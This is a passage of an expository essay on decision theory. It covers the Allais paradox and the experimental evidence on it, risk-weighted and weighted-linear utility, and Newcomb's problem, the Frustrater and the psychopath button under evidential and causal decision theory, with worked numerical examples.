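Small changes in experimental design make a large difference. When Conlisk described the same options to 212 other people in three steps, 11% showed Allais's pattern and 17% showed the reverse. In a manuscript version of their reanalysis, which covers 83 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that describing options as plain lists of outcomes and probabilities raises the rate of Allais's pattern by 13.5 percentage points. Neither expected utility nor REU as we have defined it can explain this effect, because both scores depend only on the overall probabilities.

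The pattern people show also depends on how the experimenter divides the probability. In Allais's version, going from A to B moves 11 points of probability away from 1 million, ten of them to the better prize and one to nothing. When experimenters divide the probability about equally between the two, the reverse pattern tends to appear. In one such experiment, 56% of 155 people showed the reverse pattern and only 3% showed Allais's. A person with $r(p) = p^2$ can never show the reverse pattern. Because the curve is steepest near certainty, a given increase in the risk of getting nothing lowers the value of her option at least as much when she starts from a sure prize as when she starts from a gamble. So these results also count against that risk function as a description of how people choose.

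Across the experiments with imaginary prizes, Allais's pattern was about three times as common as the reverse. With real prizes, the reverse was slightly more common. This doesn't show that people would stop choosing A and D if the millions were real, because nobody has run Allais's choice with real millions. In all but one of the real-money experiments in the manuscript, the top prize was less than 110 dollars, and many of those experiments divided the probability equally.

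Allais's second problem, now known as the common-ratio effect, is more common in experiments. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's version, people prefer 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. In 143 experimental designs, Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect in 85, its reverse in 15, and neither in 43. REU with $r(p) = p^2$ can't produce the effect, since dividing both probabilities by four divides both scores by sixteen, but REU with $r(p) = (p + p^2)/2$ can. If utility equals dollars, the 80% chance of 4,000 then scores 2,880, less than the sure 3,000, while the 20% chance of 4,000 scores 480, more than the 25% chance of 3,000, which scores about 469.

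Some of the common-ratio effect may come from random mistakes. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so someone who slightly prefers the sure 3,000 is more likely to make a mistake in the second choice. McGranaghan and co-authors argued in 2024 that this biases the usual tests. They asked people to value the gambles instead, and found no systematic effect. Others reply that valuation tests are also biased, and that the effect remains common under a stricter test of paired choices. In Allais's A-to-D problem, the difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs, so mistakes that depend only on that difference would not favour either pattern.

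Stecher and two colleagues (2020) attributed the violations to a dislike of receiving nothing, and found little or no evidence that certainty itself attracts people. To explain the violations, this dislike would have to count for more in B, where receiving nothing is unlikely, than in C and D, where it is likely, because the algebra showed that a very low utility for nothing is not enough.

### Whether A and D can be a rational choice

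Savage gave up the pattern on reflection, but other people often don't. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, and violating it was still the most common response afterwards. In a larger repeat with real payments in Osnabrück, 147 people each read an argument against the way they had chosen. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 now obeyed it, and of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 now violated it. Such experiments can show whether people find the principle convincing, but people might be wrong to accept or reject it.

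The case for the principle is that tickets 1–89 pay the same under A and B, and the same under C and D, so they can't be a reason to choose one lottery over the other. On tickets 90–100, both pairs present the same choice between 1 million on every ticket and a gamble.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that one can't judge part of a gamble without looking at the rest, because a gamble's value as a means to a person's ends can depend on its *global properties*, which are features of the whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is. Ticket 100 is the last ticket needed to guarantee a million with A, but only one of eleven winning tickets out of a hundred with C. On Buchak's view, the million is equally desirable in both cases, but securing it on ticket 100 adds more to A's value than to C's. She thinks that anyone who insists equally good parts must be interchangeable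 is assuming the conclusion. Defenders of the independence axiom could fairly say the same about her appeal to global properties. Each side has a coherent account of why tickets 1–89 do or don't matter, and neither account refutes the other.

A defender of expected utility can instead accept the choices and deny that they violate the theory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that the outcomes in Allais's problem may leave out something the agent cares about. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 100 gets nothing after a 99% chance of at least a million, and may be badly frustrated. If she had taken D, she would have expected to get nothing anyway. If we give "nothing, and frustrated" its own utility, the contradiction disappears.

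How much frustration this requires depends on the other utilities. If 1 million is worth 1 to her and 5 million is worth 1.15, then B averages 1.005 before we count frustration, so she prefers A as long as "nothing, and frustrated" is worth less than −0.5. If 5 million is worth 2, "nothing, and frustrated" must be worth less than −9. The explanation is plausible for some people, but it doesn't apply to a person who expects no such feelings and still prefers A and D.

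Richard Pettigrew's blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* gives a redescription that covers everyone whose preferences fit REU. He assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and the act that led to it, so getting 1 million from B can be worth more or less than getting it from A. If these pairs could have any utilities, expected utility could fit any ranking of acts, and the theory would be empty. Pettigrew avoids this by using the risk function to fix the new utilities. He multiplies each old utility by the total weight that REU gives to outcomes of that utility, divided by their probability. The table applies his method to option B, first with the utilities we have been using and then with 1 added to each.

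| Result of B | Probability | Multiplier | Old utility | New utility | New utility with 1 added to each old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 1 million | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| 5 million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With the new utilities in the fifth column, B has an ordinary expected utility of 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.9901, the same as its REU. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore prefer A to B and D to C.

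Buchak had already objected that redescriptions like this mix means with ends. On her view, acts are means to outcomes, so a person should assign utilities only to outcomes and work out the value of acts from them. Pettigrew replies that people reasonably care how outcomes come about. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he points out that someone may find a prisoner's death worse if she kills him herself than if a firing squad does. He suggests that when we speak loosely of the utility of 50 pounds, we mean the utility of receiving it for certain.

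Buchak accepts that Pettigrew's method gives a consistent set of numbers, but argues that they don't describe a recognisable attitude. In the table, getting 5 million from B is worth less than getting 1 million from B. More seriously, adding 1 to every old utility changes none of the person's preferences between acts, but it changes the order of the new utilities. In the fifth column 5 million is better than nothing, and in the last column it is worse. If there is a fact about which of these results she would rather have, Pettigrew's numbers can't represent it. Buchak's utilities keep their order, and one can say separately what the probabilities and the risk function contribute.

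This objection succeeds against the claim that Pettigrew has discovered what such a person really wants. It is weaker against someone who uses utilities only to summarise preferences between acts, since the two columns do that equally well. But such a summary gives no independent reason to call the person an expected-utility maximiser rather than an REU maximiser.

Pettigrew argues separately that a rational person should score acts by their expected utility. Suppose one bet pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, another pays 100 if it lands tails, and a third option pays 50 for certain. All three have an expected utility of 50, while REU with $r(p) = p^2$ gives them scores of 25, 25 and 50. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up squared errors, the expected-utility scores have a total inaccuracy of 50² + 50²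 = 5,000 and the REU scores 75² + 25² = 6,250. Pettigrew proves that whenever someone's scores depart from expected utility, some set of expected-utility scores, perhaps based on different probabilities, is closer to the truth in every state.

Buchak answers that this person doesn't think all errors matter equally. She would rather overrate a bet that wins than one that loses. If errors about the losing result count three times as much as errors about the winning one, then 25 is the best estimate for each bet. In any case, Buchak thinks these scores are meant to rank acts, not to predict how they turn out. She concedes that an REU maximiser can't regard her scores as accurate estimates unless accuracy depends on whether the result is good or bad. A person who already thinks of an act's value as an estimate will find this a serious drawback. For everyone else, the squared-error measure assumes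 that good and bad results should be treated alike, which is the point in dispute.

Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that, over a series of choices, people who violate the principle can end up following a strategy that does worse in every state than another they could have followed. Buchak disputes that the better strategy was available to them in the relevant sense.

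Briggs's other criticism is that REU doesn't always let someone simplify a decision by evaluating groups of cases separately. She describes someone thinking of buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed, may come with a free topping, and may have an unwelcome additive in the topping. The possible results have utilities of −50, −30 and −45 if the yogurt is cursed, and 10, 30 and 15 if it isn't. An expected-utility maximiser can average the cursed cases, average the others, and then combine the two results, or can equally well start by separating the cases with a topping from those without. Under REU, the value of one group of cases can depend on what happens in the others.

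Buchak shows that an REU maximiser can consider groups of results separately when the groups don't overlap in value. This works for "cursed" and "uncursed", because every cursed result is worse than every uncursed one, but not for "topping" and "no topping", whose values overlap. Buchak finds this sensible, since whether the yogurt is cursed should matter most to the buyer.

Allais's problem is harder to simplify. Savage's reasoning separates tickets 1–89 from tickets 90–100. In option B, tickets 90–100 include both the best outcome and the worst, while tickets 1–89 fall between them. So under REU one can't work out what tickets 90–100 contribute to B and then ignore the rest, though one can for A, C and D. Buchak's condition identifies where Savage's simplification fails, but a person must know how all the outcomes compare before she can tell which simplifications are safe. That is a practical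 drawback, even if it isn't evidence of irrationality.

### Weighted utility

Someone can reject independence without adopting REU. Bottomley and Williamson, in *Rational risk-aversion* (2024), defend *weighted-linear utility theory*, in which each outcome has a weight $w$ as well as a utility:

$$WLU = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,w(x_i)\,u(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\,w(x_i)}$$

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. A cautious person gives bad outcomes more weight. An outcome's weight depends on the outcome itself, whereas in REU it depends on how the outcome ranks within the gamble. The outcome's share of the total weight still depends on the gamble's other outcomes.

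To see how this produces Allais's pattern, suppose the utilities are still 0, 1 and 2, and that winning nothing has a weight of 20 and each of the other prizes a weight of 1. A still scores 1 and B scores 1.09/(0.2 + 0.89 + 0.1) ≈ 0.92, so A is better. C scores 0.11/(17.8 + 0.11) ≈ 0.006 and D scores 0.20/(18 + 0.1) ≈ 0.011, so D is better. In B, the 1% chance of winning nothing accounts for about 17% of the total weight. In C and D, winning nothing already has more than 99% of the weight, so making it slightly more likely changes little. With these utilities, and equal weights for the two prizes, the weight for winning nothing must be above 10 to give the pattern, and a person who gave it less weight than that would choose B over A.

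Bottomley and Williamson's main objection to REU is that it violates *betweenness*. If two gambles are equally good, a person should not mind tossing a coin to decide between them. The rescuer with $r(p) = p^2$ values both S, which saves 4 people for certain, and L, which saves 16 or nobody with equal probability, at 4 lives. If she tosses a coin between S and L, she has a ¼ chance of saving 16, a ½ chance of saving 4 and a ¼ chance of saving nobody. The REU of this mixture is (¾)² × 4 + (¼)² × 12 = 3. She would therefore give up almost one life's worth of value to avoid choosing at random between two options she considers equally good. Weighted utility never has this result, because the score of a mixture lies between the scores of the gambles in it.

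The rescuer's attitude to the coin toss is hard to defend by pointing to risk. The mixture is riskier than S, but it is less likely than L to save nobody, and she thinks L is as good as S. A defender of REU might answer that betweenness, like independence, begs the question because it restricts global properties. But betweenness is the weaker restriction, and rejecting it requires a further reason.

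The economist Mark Machina gives an apparent counterexample to betweenness. A mother with one treat would rather toss a coin to decide which of her two children gets it than simply give it to either. She prefers the mixture to each of its options, but only because a fair toss matters to her. If we include fairness in the outcomes, she no longer violates betweenness. The numbers of lives saved provide no such explanation for the rescuer's aversion to mixing S and L.

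Bottomley and Williamson also object that expected utility and REU both require risk to matter in the same way whether the stakes are loose change or millions. REU applies the same function $r$ to every prize. They think a reasonable person may be more cautious when more is at stake, and the weights in their theory can vary with the size of the outcome.

In experiments, Allais's pattern is more common with large imaginary prizes than with small ones, but this supports the objection less than it may seem to, because REU can predict the difference without changing the risk function. If utility is nearly proportional to money for small sums, 5 dollars is worth about five times as much as 1 dollar, and a person with $r(p) = p^2$ takes B and D. If 5 million is worth only twice as much to her as 1 million, she takes A and D. To separate the two theories, an experiment would have to change the stakes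 while keeping the ratios between utilities the same.

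## Newcomb's problem under different scoring rules

In Allais's problem, people agree which gamble each option offers but disagree about how to score it. In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960, they disagree about the gambles themselves, though they agree about the money. An agent sees a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box, and she may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a reliable predictor predicted her choice. If the predictor expected her to take only the opaque box, it put a million dollars in that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. The agent knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

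Nozick tried the problem on friends and students before publishing it. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly", as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes him.

Let $q$ be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever option the agent takes. Under EDT, she asks what she would expect to find if she learned that she takes only the opaque box. The answer is a million dollars with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise. If she learned that she takes both, she would expect 1,000 dollars with probability $q$ and 1,001,000 otherwise. Her average winnings are higher with one box when

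$$1{,}000{,}000\,q > 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above 0.5005. The predictor hardly has to do better than a coin. At an accuracy of 95%, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses, the averages are 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for both.

Under CDT, the agent assigns the same probability $c$ to the million being in the opaque box, whichever option she supposes. Taking only the opaque box gives her 1,000,000 dollars with probability $c$ and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes gives her 1,001,000 dollars with probability $c$ and 1,000 dollars otherwise. Taking both therefore pays 1,000 dollars more on average, whatever $c$ is, as Spencer and Wells show in *Why Take Both Boxes?* The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this difference.

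FDT gives the same gambles as EDT if the predictor works by reproducing the agent's reasoning, as in the case of the two people who reason alike. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point about timeless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. If the predictor instead went by a gene that happened to be common among people who take one box, FDT would presumably treat the gene like the smoking lesion and give the same gambles as CDT.

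### When the scoring rule changes the answer

So far we have scored every gamble by its average. Under CDT, changing this rule makes little difference. Taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, so if the agent always prefers more money, any rule that respects dominance favours taking both. With utility equal to dollars, REU scores one box at $1{,}000{,}000\,r(c)$ and both at $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,r(c)$. The worst-case rule scores one box at 0 dollars and both at 1,000 dollars.

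Under EDT, neither option is better at every level of luck, so the scoring rule can matter. It matters more if the transparent box holds enough to be worth protecting. Suppose it holds 400,000 dollars, and the opaque box holds a million or nothing as before. (This version and its arithmetic are ours.) Taking one box gives a million with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise, while taking both gives 400,000 with probability $q$ and 1,400,000 otherwise.

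The table shows how an evidentialist (someone who follows EDT) would score the options at an accuracy of 0.72. Each score is the sum of money she would find exactly as good as the option, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. In the REU rows, utility equals dollars, and in the square-root row, she owns nothing else.

| Scoring rule | One box | Both boxes | Accuracy above which one box is better |
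|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 720,000 | 680,000 | 0.700 |
| REU, $r(p) = p^{1.5}$ | 611,000 | 548,000 | 0.690 |
| REU, $r(p) = p^2$ | 518,000 | 478,000 | 0.700 |
| REU, $r(p) = p^3$ | 373,000 | 422,000 | 0.747 |
| Expected square root | 518,000 | 619,000 | 0.763 |
| Worst case | 0 | 400,000 | none below 1 |

Two evidentialists can agree about the predictor, the money and how to suppose an act, and still choose differently. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.72, an evidentialist who goes by the average takes one box, and one who uses REU with $r(p) = p^3$ takes both. An evidentialist who looks only at the worst case takes both even if the predictor is wrong once in a billion times. She does so in Newcomb's original version too, since 1,000 dollars is better than nothing. Whether an evidentialist should take one box therefore depends on her scoring rule, although with the original amounts only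 an extremely cautious one would take both.

With $r(p) = p^2$, the threshold stays at exactly 0.7, even though this person is quite risk-averse. Under REU, one box is better when $r(q) - r(1-q)$ is greater than 0.4, and here that difference is $q^2 - (1-q)^2 = 2q - 1$, the same as when $r(p) = p$. Whichever option she takes, a million dollars depends on whether the prediction is right. Her risk aversion reduces the value of each option by $q(1-q)$ million dollars, which is 201,600 dollars at an accuracy of 0.72. With $r(p) = p^3$ and the same accuracy, it reduces the value of one box by about 347,000 dollars but that of both boxes by only about 258,000.

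Milder caution can even favour one box. With $r(p) = p^{1.5}$, caution lowers the value of taking one box by about 109,000 dollars and of taking both by 132,000. At an accuracy of 0.695, a risk-neutral evidentialist takes both boxes, which average 705,000 dollars against 695,000 for one, but a slightly cautious evidentialist takes only the opaque box. Taking both boxes isn't simply the cautious option, because although it guarantees 400,000 dollars, under EDT it also makes it likely that she gets no more than that.

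The thresholds can be lower still. Suppose someone needs a million dollars for an operation and has no use for a smaller sum or for anything beyond the million. Under EDT, her chance of getting enough is $q$ if she takes one box and $1-q$ if she takes both, so she takes one box at any accuracy above one half. Under CDT, both options give her the same chance $c$, so she is indifferent. For a follower of CDT who respects dominance, the scoring rule can produce a tie if extra money is worthless to her, but it can't make taking one box better.

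The function $r(p) = p^2$ affects both options equally only because the same million is at stake in each. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a less fanciful problem in which two partners in crime each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that partner goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose you think there is a 68% chance that your partner will decide as you do. Under EDT, silence then means 3.24 years in prison on average and confessing means 3.4, so you stay silent if you go by the average. With $r(p) = p^2$ and utility equal to minus the number of years, silence scores about −4.76 and confessing −4.49, so you confess. Caution changes the decision here because seven years depend on your partner's choice if you stay silent and only five if you confess. At the book's own figure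 of 80%, silence scores better under both rules. Under CDT you confess at any percentage.

### What dominance takes for granted

The fact that 1,001,000 is better than 1,000,000, and 1,000 is better than nothing, is not enough to justify taking both boxes. The student who didn't want to study could make the same argument about passing and failing, and her conclusion was wrong.

Spencer and Wells give an even plainer case. A moviegoer parks her car, and a man she has every reason to believe tells her that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him 10 dollars. Whether the windshield is broken or whole when she returns, she is 10 dollars better off if she hasn't paid. If dominance held without restriction, she should refuse, even though she would then have to spend 1,000 dollars on a new windshield. People who take one box and people who take both agree that this conclusion is absurd.

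If she refuses and finds the windshield broken, the dominance argument compares her situation with having paid and still having a broken windshield. But if she had paid, her windshield would be whole. Because the comparison is with something that would not have happened, it does not show that refusing was better.

Dominance is safe only for states that are independent of the act, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three kinds of independence. States are *logically* independent of the acts if every combination is possible. They are *probabilistically* independent if learning which act the agent performs would not change the probability of any state. They are *causally* independent if the act has no influence on which state holds. "Pass" and "fail" are logically independent of studying, because a student can study and fail, but they are not probabilistically or causally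 independent of it. "Full" and "empty" in Newcomb's problem are causally independent of what the agent takes, but not probabilistically independent.

A follower of CDT requires causal independence, so she can use the states "full" and "empty" to argue for taking both boxes. Spencer and Wells call this restricted principle *causal dominance*, and think even it has exceptions when a predictor is trying to frustrate the agent. A follower of EDT requires probabilistic independence, so she rejects this argument, as she did the one for smoking. Many readers objected on the same grounds after Newcomb's problem appeared in a popular magazine column, according to Scientific American (1974).

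If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", the dominance argument disappears:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Taking one box is better in the state where the prediction is right and worse in the state where it is wrong. These states suit a follower of EDT, since the prediction has the same probability $q$ of being right whichever option the agent takes, but not a follower of CDT, because once the box is full or empty, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction was right. So one must decide how to suppose an option before checking whether it is dominated.

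A related principle, *stochastic dominance*, is neutral between EDT and CDT. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of winnings, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The principle compares gambles after the supposition rule has supplied them, so followers of both theories can accept it. Applied to CDT's gambles in our version with 400,000 dollars, it favours both boxes. Applied to EDT's gambles, it favours both boxes if the accuracy is one half or less, and one box if the predictor is infallible. Between those limits it ranks neither option above the other, because one box gives a better chance of at least a million and both boxes give a better chance of at least 400,000. This is why the thresholds in the table can vary so much.

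The neutral principle doesn't determine which gambles to use, so the argument about Newcomb's problem has to appeal to something else. The textbook gives an argument, going back to Nozick, for the causal view. Imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much as possible. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent knows what the advice would be without hearing it, so it seems the agent should follow it.

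An evidentialist can reply that the agent has to act on what she knows, and that she doesn't know whether the box is full. But under EDT with average money as the score, she would pay to avoid free information. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless she pays 100,000 dollars. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, so with a predictor that is 95% accurate she expects 51,000 dollars. If she pays and then takes one box, she expects 850,000, so she pays. Skyrms raised this objection in 1982, and it seems serious to us.

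The argument for taking one box is that most people who do so leave with a million dollars, while most people who take both leave with 1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and that this is no reason to buy a business-class ticket. Spencer and Wells say that people who take one box usually choose in a room containing more than a million dollars, and people who take both usually choose in a room containing only 1,000. The reply assumes that we should judge a choice by what the person could have got once the contents of the boxes were fixed, an assumption that people who take one box reject.

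### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's

The table of thresholds relies on the assumption that REU can score EDT's gambles, but there is a technical reason to doubt this. Savage's framework assigns probabilities only to states and uses the same ones for every act, whereas EDT's probabilities can vary with the act. Buchak developed REU in Savage's framework, and her representation theorem roughly follows his, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She counts Savage's theory as in effect causal, so it is natural to read REU causally too.

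Jeffrey works with propositions only. "I take one box", "the box is full" and "I get a million" all have both a probability and a desirability. If two propositions $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the desirability of "$A$ or $B$" is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

This makes an act's desirability the average desirability of the ways it might turn out, given that the agent does it, which is EDT's formula. Because Jeffrey's framework requires this averaging, an evidentialist who follows him might seem unable to be averse to risk as such.

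Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, keep Jeffrey's averaging but allow for risk aversion by adding propositions about objective chances, such as "there is a one-half chance that I get 100 dollars". A person can desire such a chance more or less than half as much as she desires the 100 dollars. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory rules this out, because it makes the value of a chance proportional to its size. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that consistency doesn't require this proportionality, which is a claim about what is worth wanting. They also think risk aversion belongs among a person's desires. Buchak says that the risk function represents neither a belief nor a desire, but they reply that a risk-averse person wants the world to be a certain way, since she hedges her bets to make it so.

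Their theory isn't REU in different notation. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, and you think these are equally likely. A bet pays 10 dollars if the coin lands heads. REU gives the bet the same score for either coin, because your probability of winning is one half in both cases. On Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, the fair coin gives you a one-half chance of 10 dollars, and the other coin gives you either a certainty of 10 dollars or no chance at all. If you value money in proportion to its amount but value a half chance of 10 dollars at only 2.50, the bet on the fair coin is worth 2.50 to you. The bet on the other coin is worth the average of 10 and nothing, which is 5. (Most people prefer the fair coin, which Stefánsson and Bradley explain by supposing that a half chance is worth more than half the prize.)

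The opaque box is like the second coin. By the time the agent chooses, the chance that it is full is either one or zero, and she doesn't know which. So if we apply their theory to our version of Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist who values money in proportion to its amount takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.7, however much she dislikes objective chances. At 0.72 she therefore takes one box, while the evidentialist who uses REU with $r(p) = p^3$ takes both. She would have reason to be more cautious if the predictor had arranged a lottery to take place after her choice, or if she cared about what the chances were before the predictor acted.

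Philosophers usually state CDT and theories of risk aversion in Savage's framework, and EDT in Jeffrey's. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, considers this as a reason to tie risk aversion to CDT, and calls it "technical, and not very compelling". EDT can also be stated in Savage's framework and CDT in Jeffrey's, and Stefánsson and Bradley have shown that Jeffrey's can accommodate risk aversion. Wilkinson suspects that writers on EDT and CDT usually assume risk neutrality to save space, or because they haven't thought of the alternative.

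Newcomb's problem supports his view of EDT. If an evidentialist takes "right" and "wrong" as her states, she needs only one probability for each, as Savage's framework requires, and REU gives exactly the scores in our table. CDT fits Jeffrey's framework just as well. Gallow sets out Lewis's version, in which the value of an act is $\sum_K P(K)\,V(AK)$. Each $K$ is a hypothesis about how things depend on what the agent does, and $V$ is a desirability that averages as Jeffrey's does. Lewis departs from Jeffrey only in weighting each hypothesis by the probability it has before the agent supposes an act.

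A further question is whether a cautious evidentialist could derive her whole theory from axioms about preference, as Buchak does for REU. Suitable states are easy to find in Newcomb's problem because the predictor is equally accurate whichever option the agent takes. If the accuracy differed, the states "right" and "wrong" would no longer be probabilistically independent of her act, and she would need a finer set of states, such as ones that specify how the predictor would respond to each disposition. That is inconvenient, but it gives her no reason to become risk-neutral or to adopt CDT. Wilkinson thinks that EDT leads to risk neutrality in moral choices, but his argument depends on how many other people decide as the agent does, not on which framework she uses.

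## A safe envelope and a predictor who works against you

In Newcomb's problem, changing the scoring rule made little difference to *causalists* (followers of CDT), because taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box contains. It can matter more when no option is best in every state. Spencer and Wells describe such a case, the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing 40 dollars. The boxes hold 100 dollars in total, which a reliable predictor that wants to frustrate her divided between them yesterday. If the predictor expected her to take one box, it put all the money in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put 50 dollars in each. The agent knows all this.

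| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A causalist who scores gambles by their average never takes the envelope. The two boxes together contain 100 dollars in every column, so their averages add up to 100 dollars whatever probabilities she gives the three predictions, and at least one box must average 50 dollars or more.

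Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope anyway. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 5% of the time. People who take a box leave with $7.50 on average, so an evidentialist who goes by the average takes the envelope. But Spencer and Wells can't use this comparison to support their view, because they favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where people who do so also leave with less.

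Their main argument is about whether an agent can knowingly follow the advice. In Newcomb's problem, she can be confident both that she will take both boxes and that doing so has the higher causal expected utility. In the Frustrater, if she is confident that she will take A, she is confident that the money is in B. If she is confident that she will take the envelope, she thinks each box holds 50 dollars. Whatever she expects to do, another option has higher causal expected utility. Spencer and Wells conclude that causal expected utility can't guide her here, and so has no bearing on what she ought to choose.

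They also give the everyday example of a commuter who can go home by ferry or by one of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies from day to day. Commuters tend to think alike, so the highway she picks will probably be the slow one.

### A cautious causalist

Solomon (2025) replies in the preprint *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that a risk-averse causalist can take the envelope. Suppose she gives probability 0.5 to the predictor having expected her to take the envelope, 0.25 to box A and 0.25 to box B. Each box then gives her a 75% chance of at least 50 dollars and a 25% chance of 100. With utility equal to dollars and $r(p) = p^2$, each box's REU is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25. The envelope scores 40, so she takes it.

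The proof that a causalist never takes the envelope depends on the two averages adding up to 100. With this risk function, the risk-weighted scores of the two boxes can add up to as little as 50, so both can be below 40.

Spencer and Wells offered the Frustrater as a counterexample to CDT, but the unwelcome result follows from CDT together with scoring by averages. Someone who rejects the result could give up either one. An apparent objection to a supposition rule may therefore be an objection to the scoring rule paired with it. Solomon doesn't say whether risk aversion is rational. If it is, he thinks causalists should adopt REU and accept the envelope. If it isn't, they can say that the envelope tempts people for the same bad reason as the sure million in Allais's problem.

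### Deliberating until nothing changes

The probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 may change as an agent makes up her mind, because she learns something about the prediction in doing so. The standard illustration is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper discussed. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus and learns that they have an appointment the next day. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago, names the city where the man will be, and it is never wrong. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Under CDT he should go wherever he thinks Death is less likely to be. But as he leans towards either city, he becomes more confident that the book names it, and the other city starts to look better. Philosophers call such a decision *unstable*.

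Many causalists, including Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce, respond that a rational agent shouldn't act until she has taken this evidence into account. She scores her options with her current beliefs and becomes a little more confident that she will take the one that scores highest. She then revises her beliefs about the prediction and scores the options again. She stops when another round would change nothing, which requires all the options she might still take to have the same score. In Damascus this happens when the man gives each city a probability of one half. If living is worth 100 to him and dying 0, staying and fleeing are both worth 50, so he is indifferent.

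In the Frustrater, a risk-neutral causalist who deliberates like this soon drops the envelope and ends up divided equally between the boxes. For someone with $r(p) = p^2$, each box scores only about 25 at that point, so she starts to favour the envelope. As she does, she becomes more confident that each box holds 50 dollars, and the scores of the boxes rise. If she thinks A and B equally likely to have been the prediction, and gives probability $e$ to the envelope, each box scores

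$$25(1 + e^2)$$

This reaches 40 when $e$ is about 0.77. Solomon calculates that, with a predictor that is 90% accurate, she is then about 85% confident that she will take the envelope and about 7% confident that she will take each box.

At this equilibrium all three options score 40, so the 85% doesn't mean that the envelope is better. Solomon suggests that the figure might be only a belief about what she will do, or part of a *mixed strategy*, in which she takes each option with the stated probability. The mixed strategy would make the envelope her usual choice, but Spencer and Wells assume that she can't randomise, perhaps because the Frustrater punishes people who do.

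Ahmed finds it strange that a person could be fairly confident of doing one thing while indifferent between that and another. In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between two equally good stacks of hay. She can settle on one, and be confident that she will take it, without thinking it better. He also suggests that in an unstable decision a process below conscious reasoning may select the act, so that the agent controls how inclined she is towards each act but not exactly what she does. Either answer makes sense of Solomon's equilibrium, but neither turns it into a recommendation to take the envelope, which is what Spencer and Wells wanted from a decision theory.

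### The psychopath button

Andy Egan's much-discussed case against CDT has a similar structure. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he isn't willing to die for it, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. In Solomon's version, pressing is worth 100 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Paul thinks that 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, and that 5% of those who wouldn't press are.

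Under CDT, Paul uses his current probability of being a psychopath, because pressing the button doesn't make anyone one. If that probability is 0.05, pressing has an expected value of −1,000 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.95 = 45, so he should press. Most people think he shouldn't. If Paul is cautious, with $r(p) = p^2$, pressing scores −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so he doesn't press.

But the margin is small. If Paul's probability of being a psychopath were 0.04, pressing would score about 14 and he would press, whether or not he is cautious. Solomon answers that everyone must allow pressing at some level of confidence, since otherwise nobody could risk death for a benefit. This is true, but people who object to pressing seem to be thinking about what it would reveal about Paul, which the calculation leaves out.

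Paul's 0.05 is the rate among people who don't press, so he can start there only if he is already sure he won't press. If he becomes more inclined to press as he deliberates, the probability rises. A risk-neutral Paul reaches equilibrium when he is about 95% confident that he won't press, while a cautious Paul becomes certain that he won't. So even without risk aversion, a causalist who takes account of her own inclinations can explain most of the reluctance to press.

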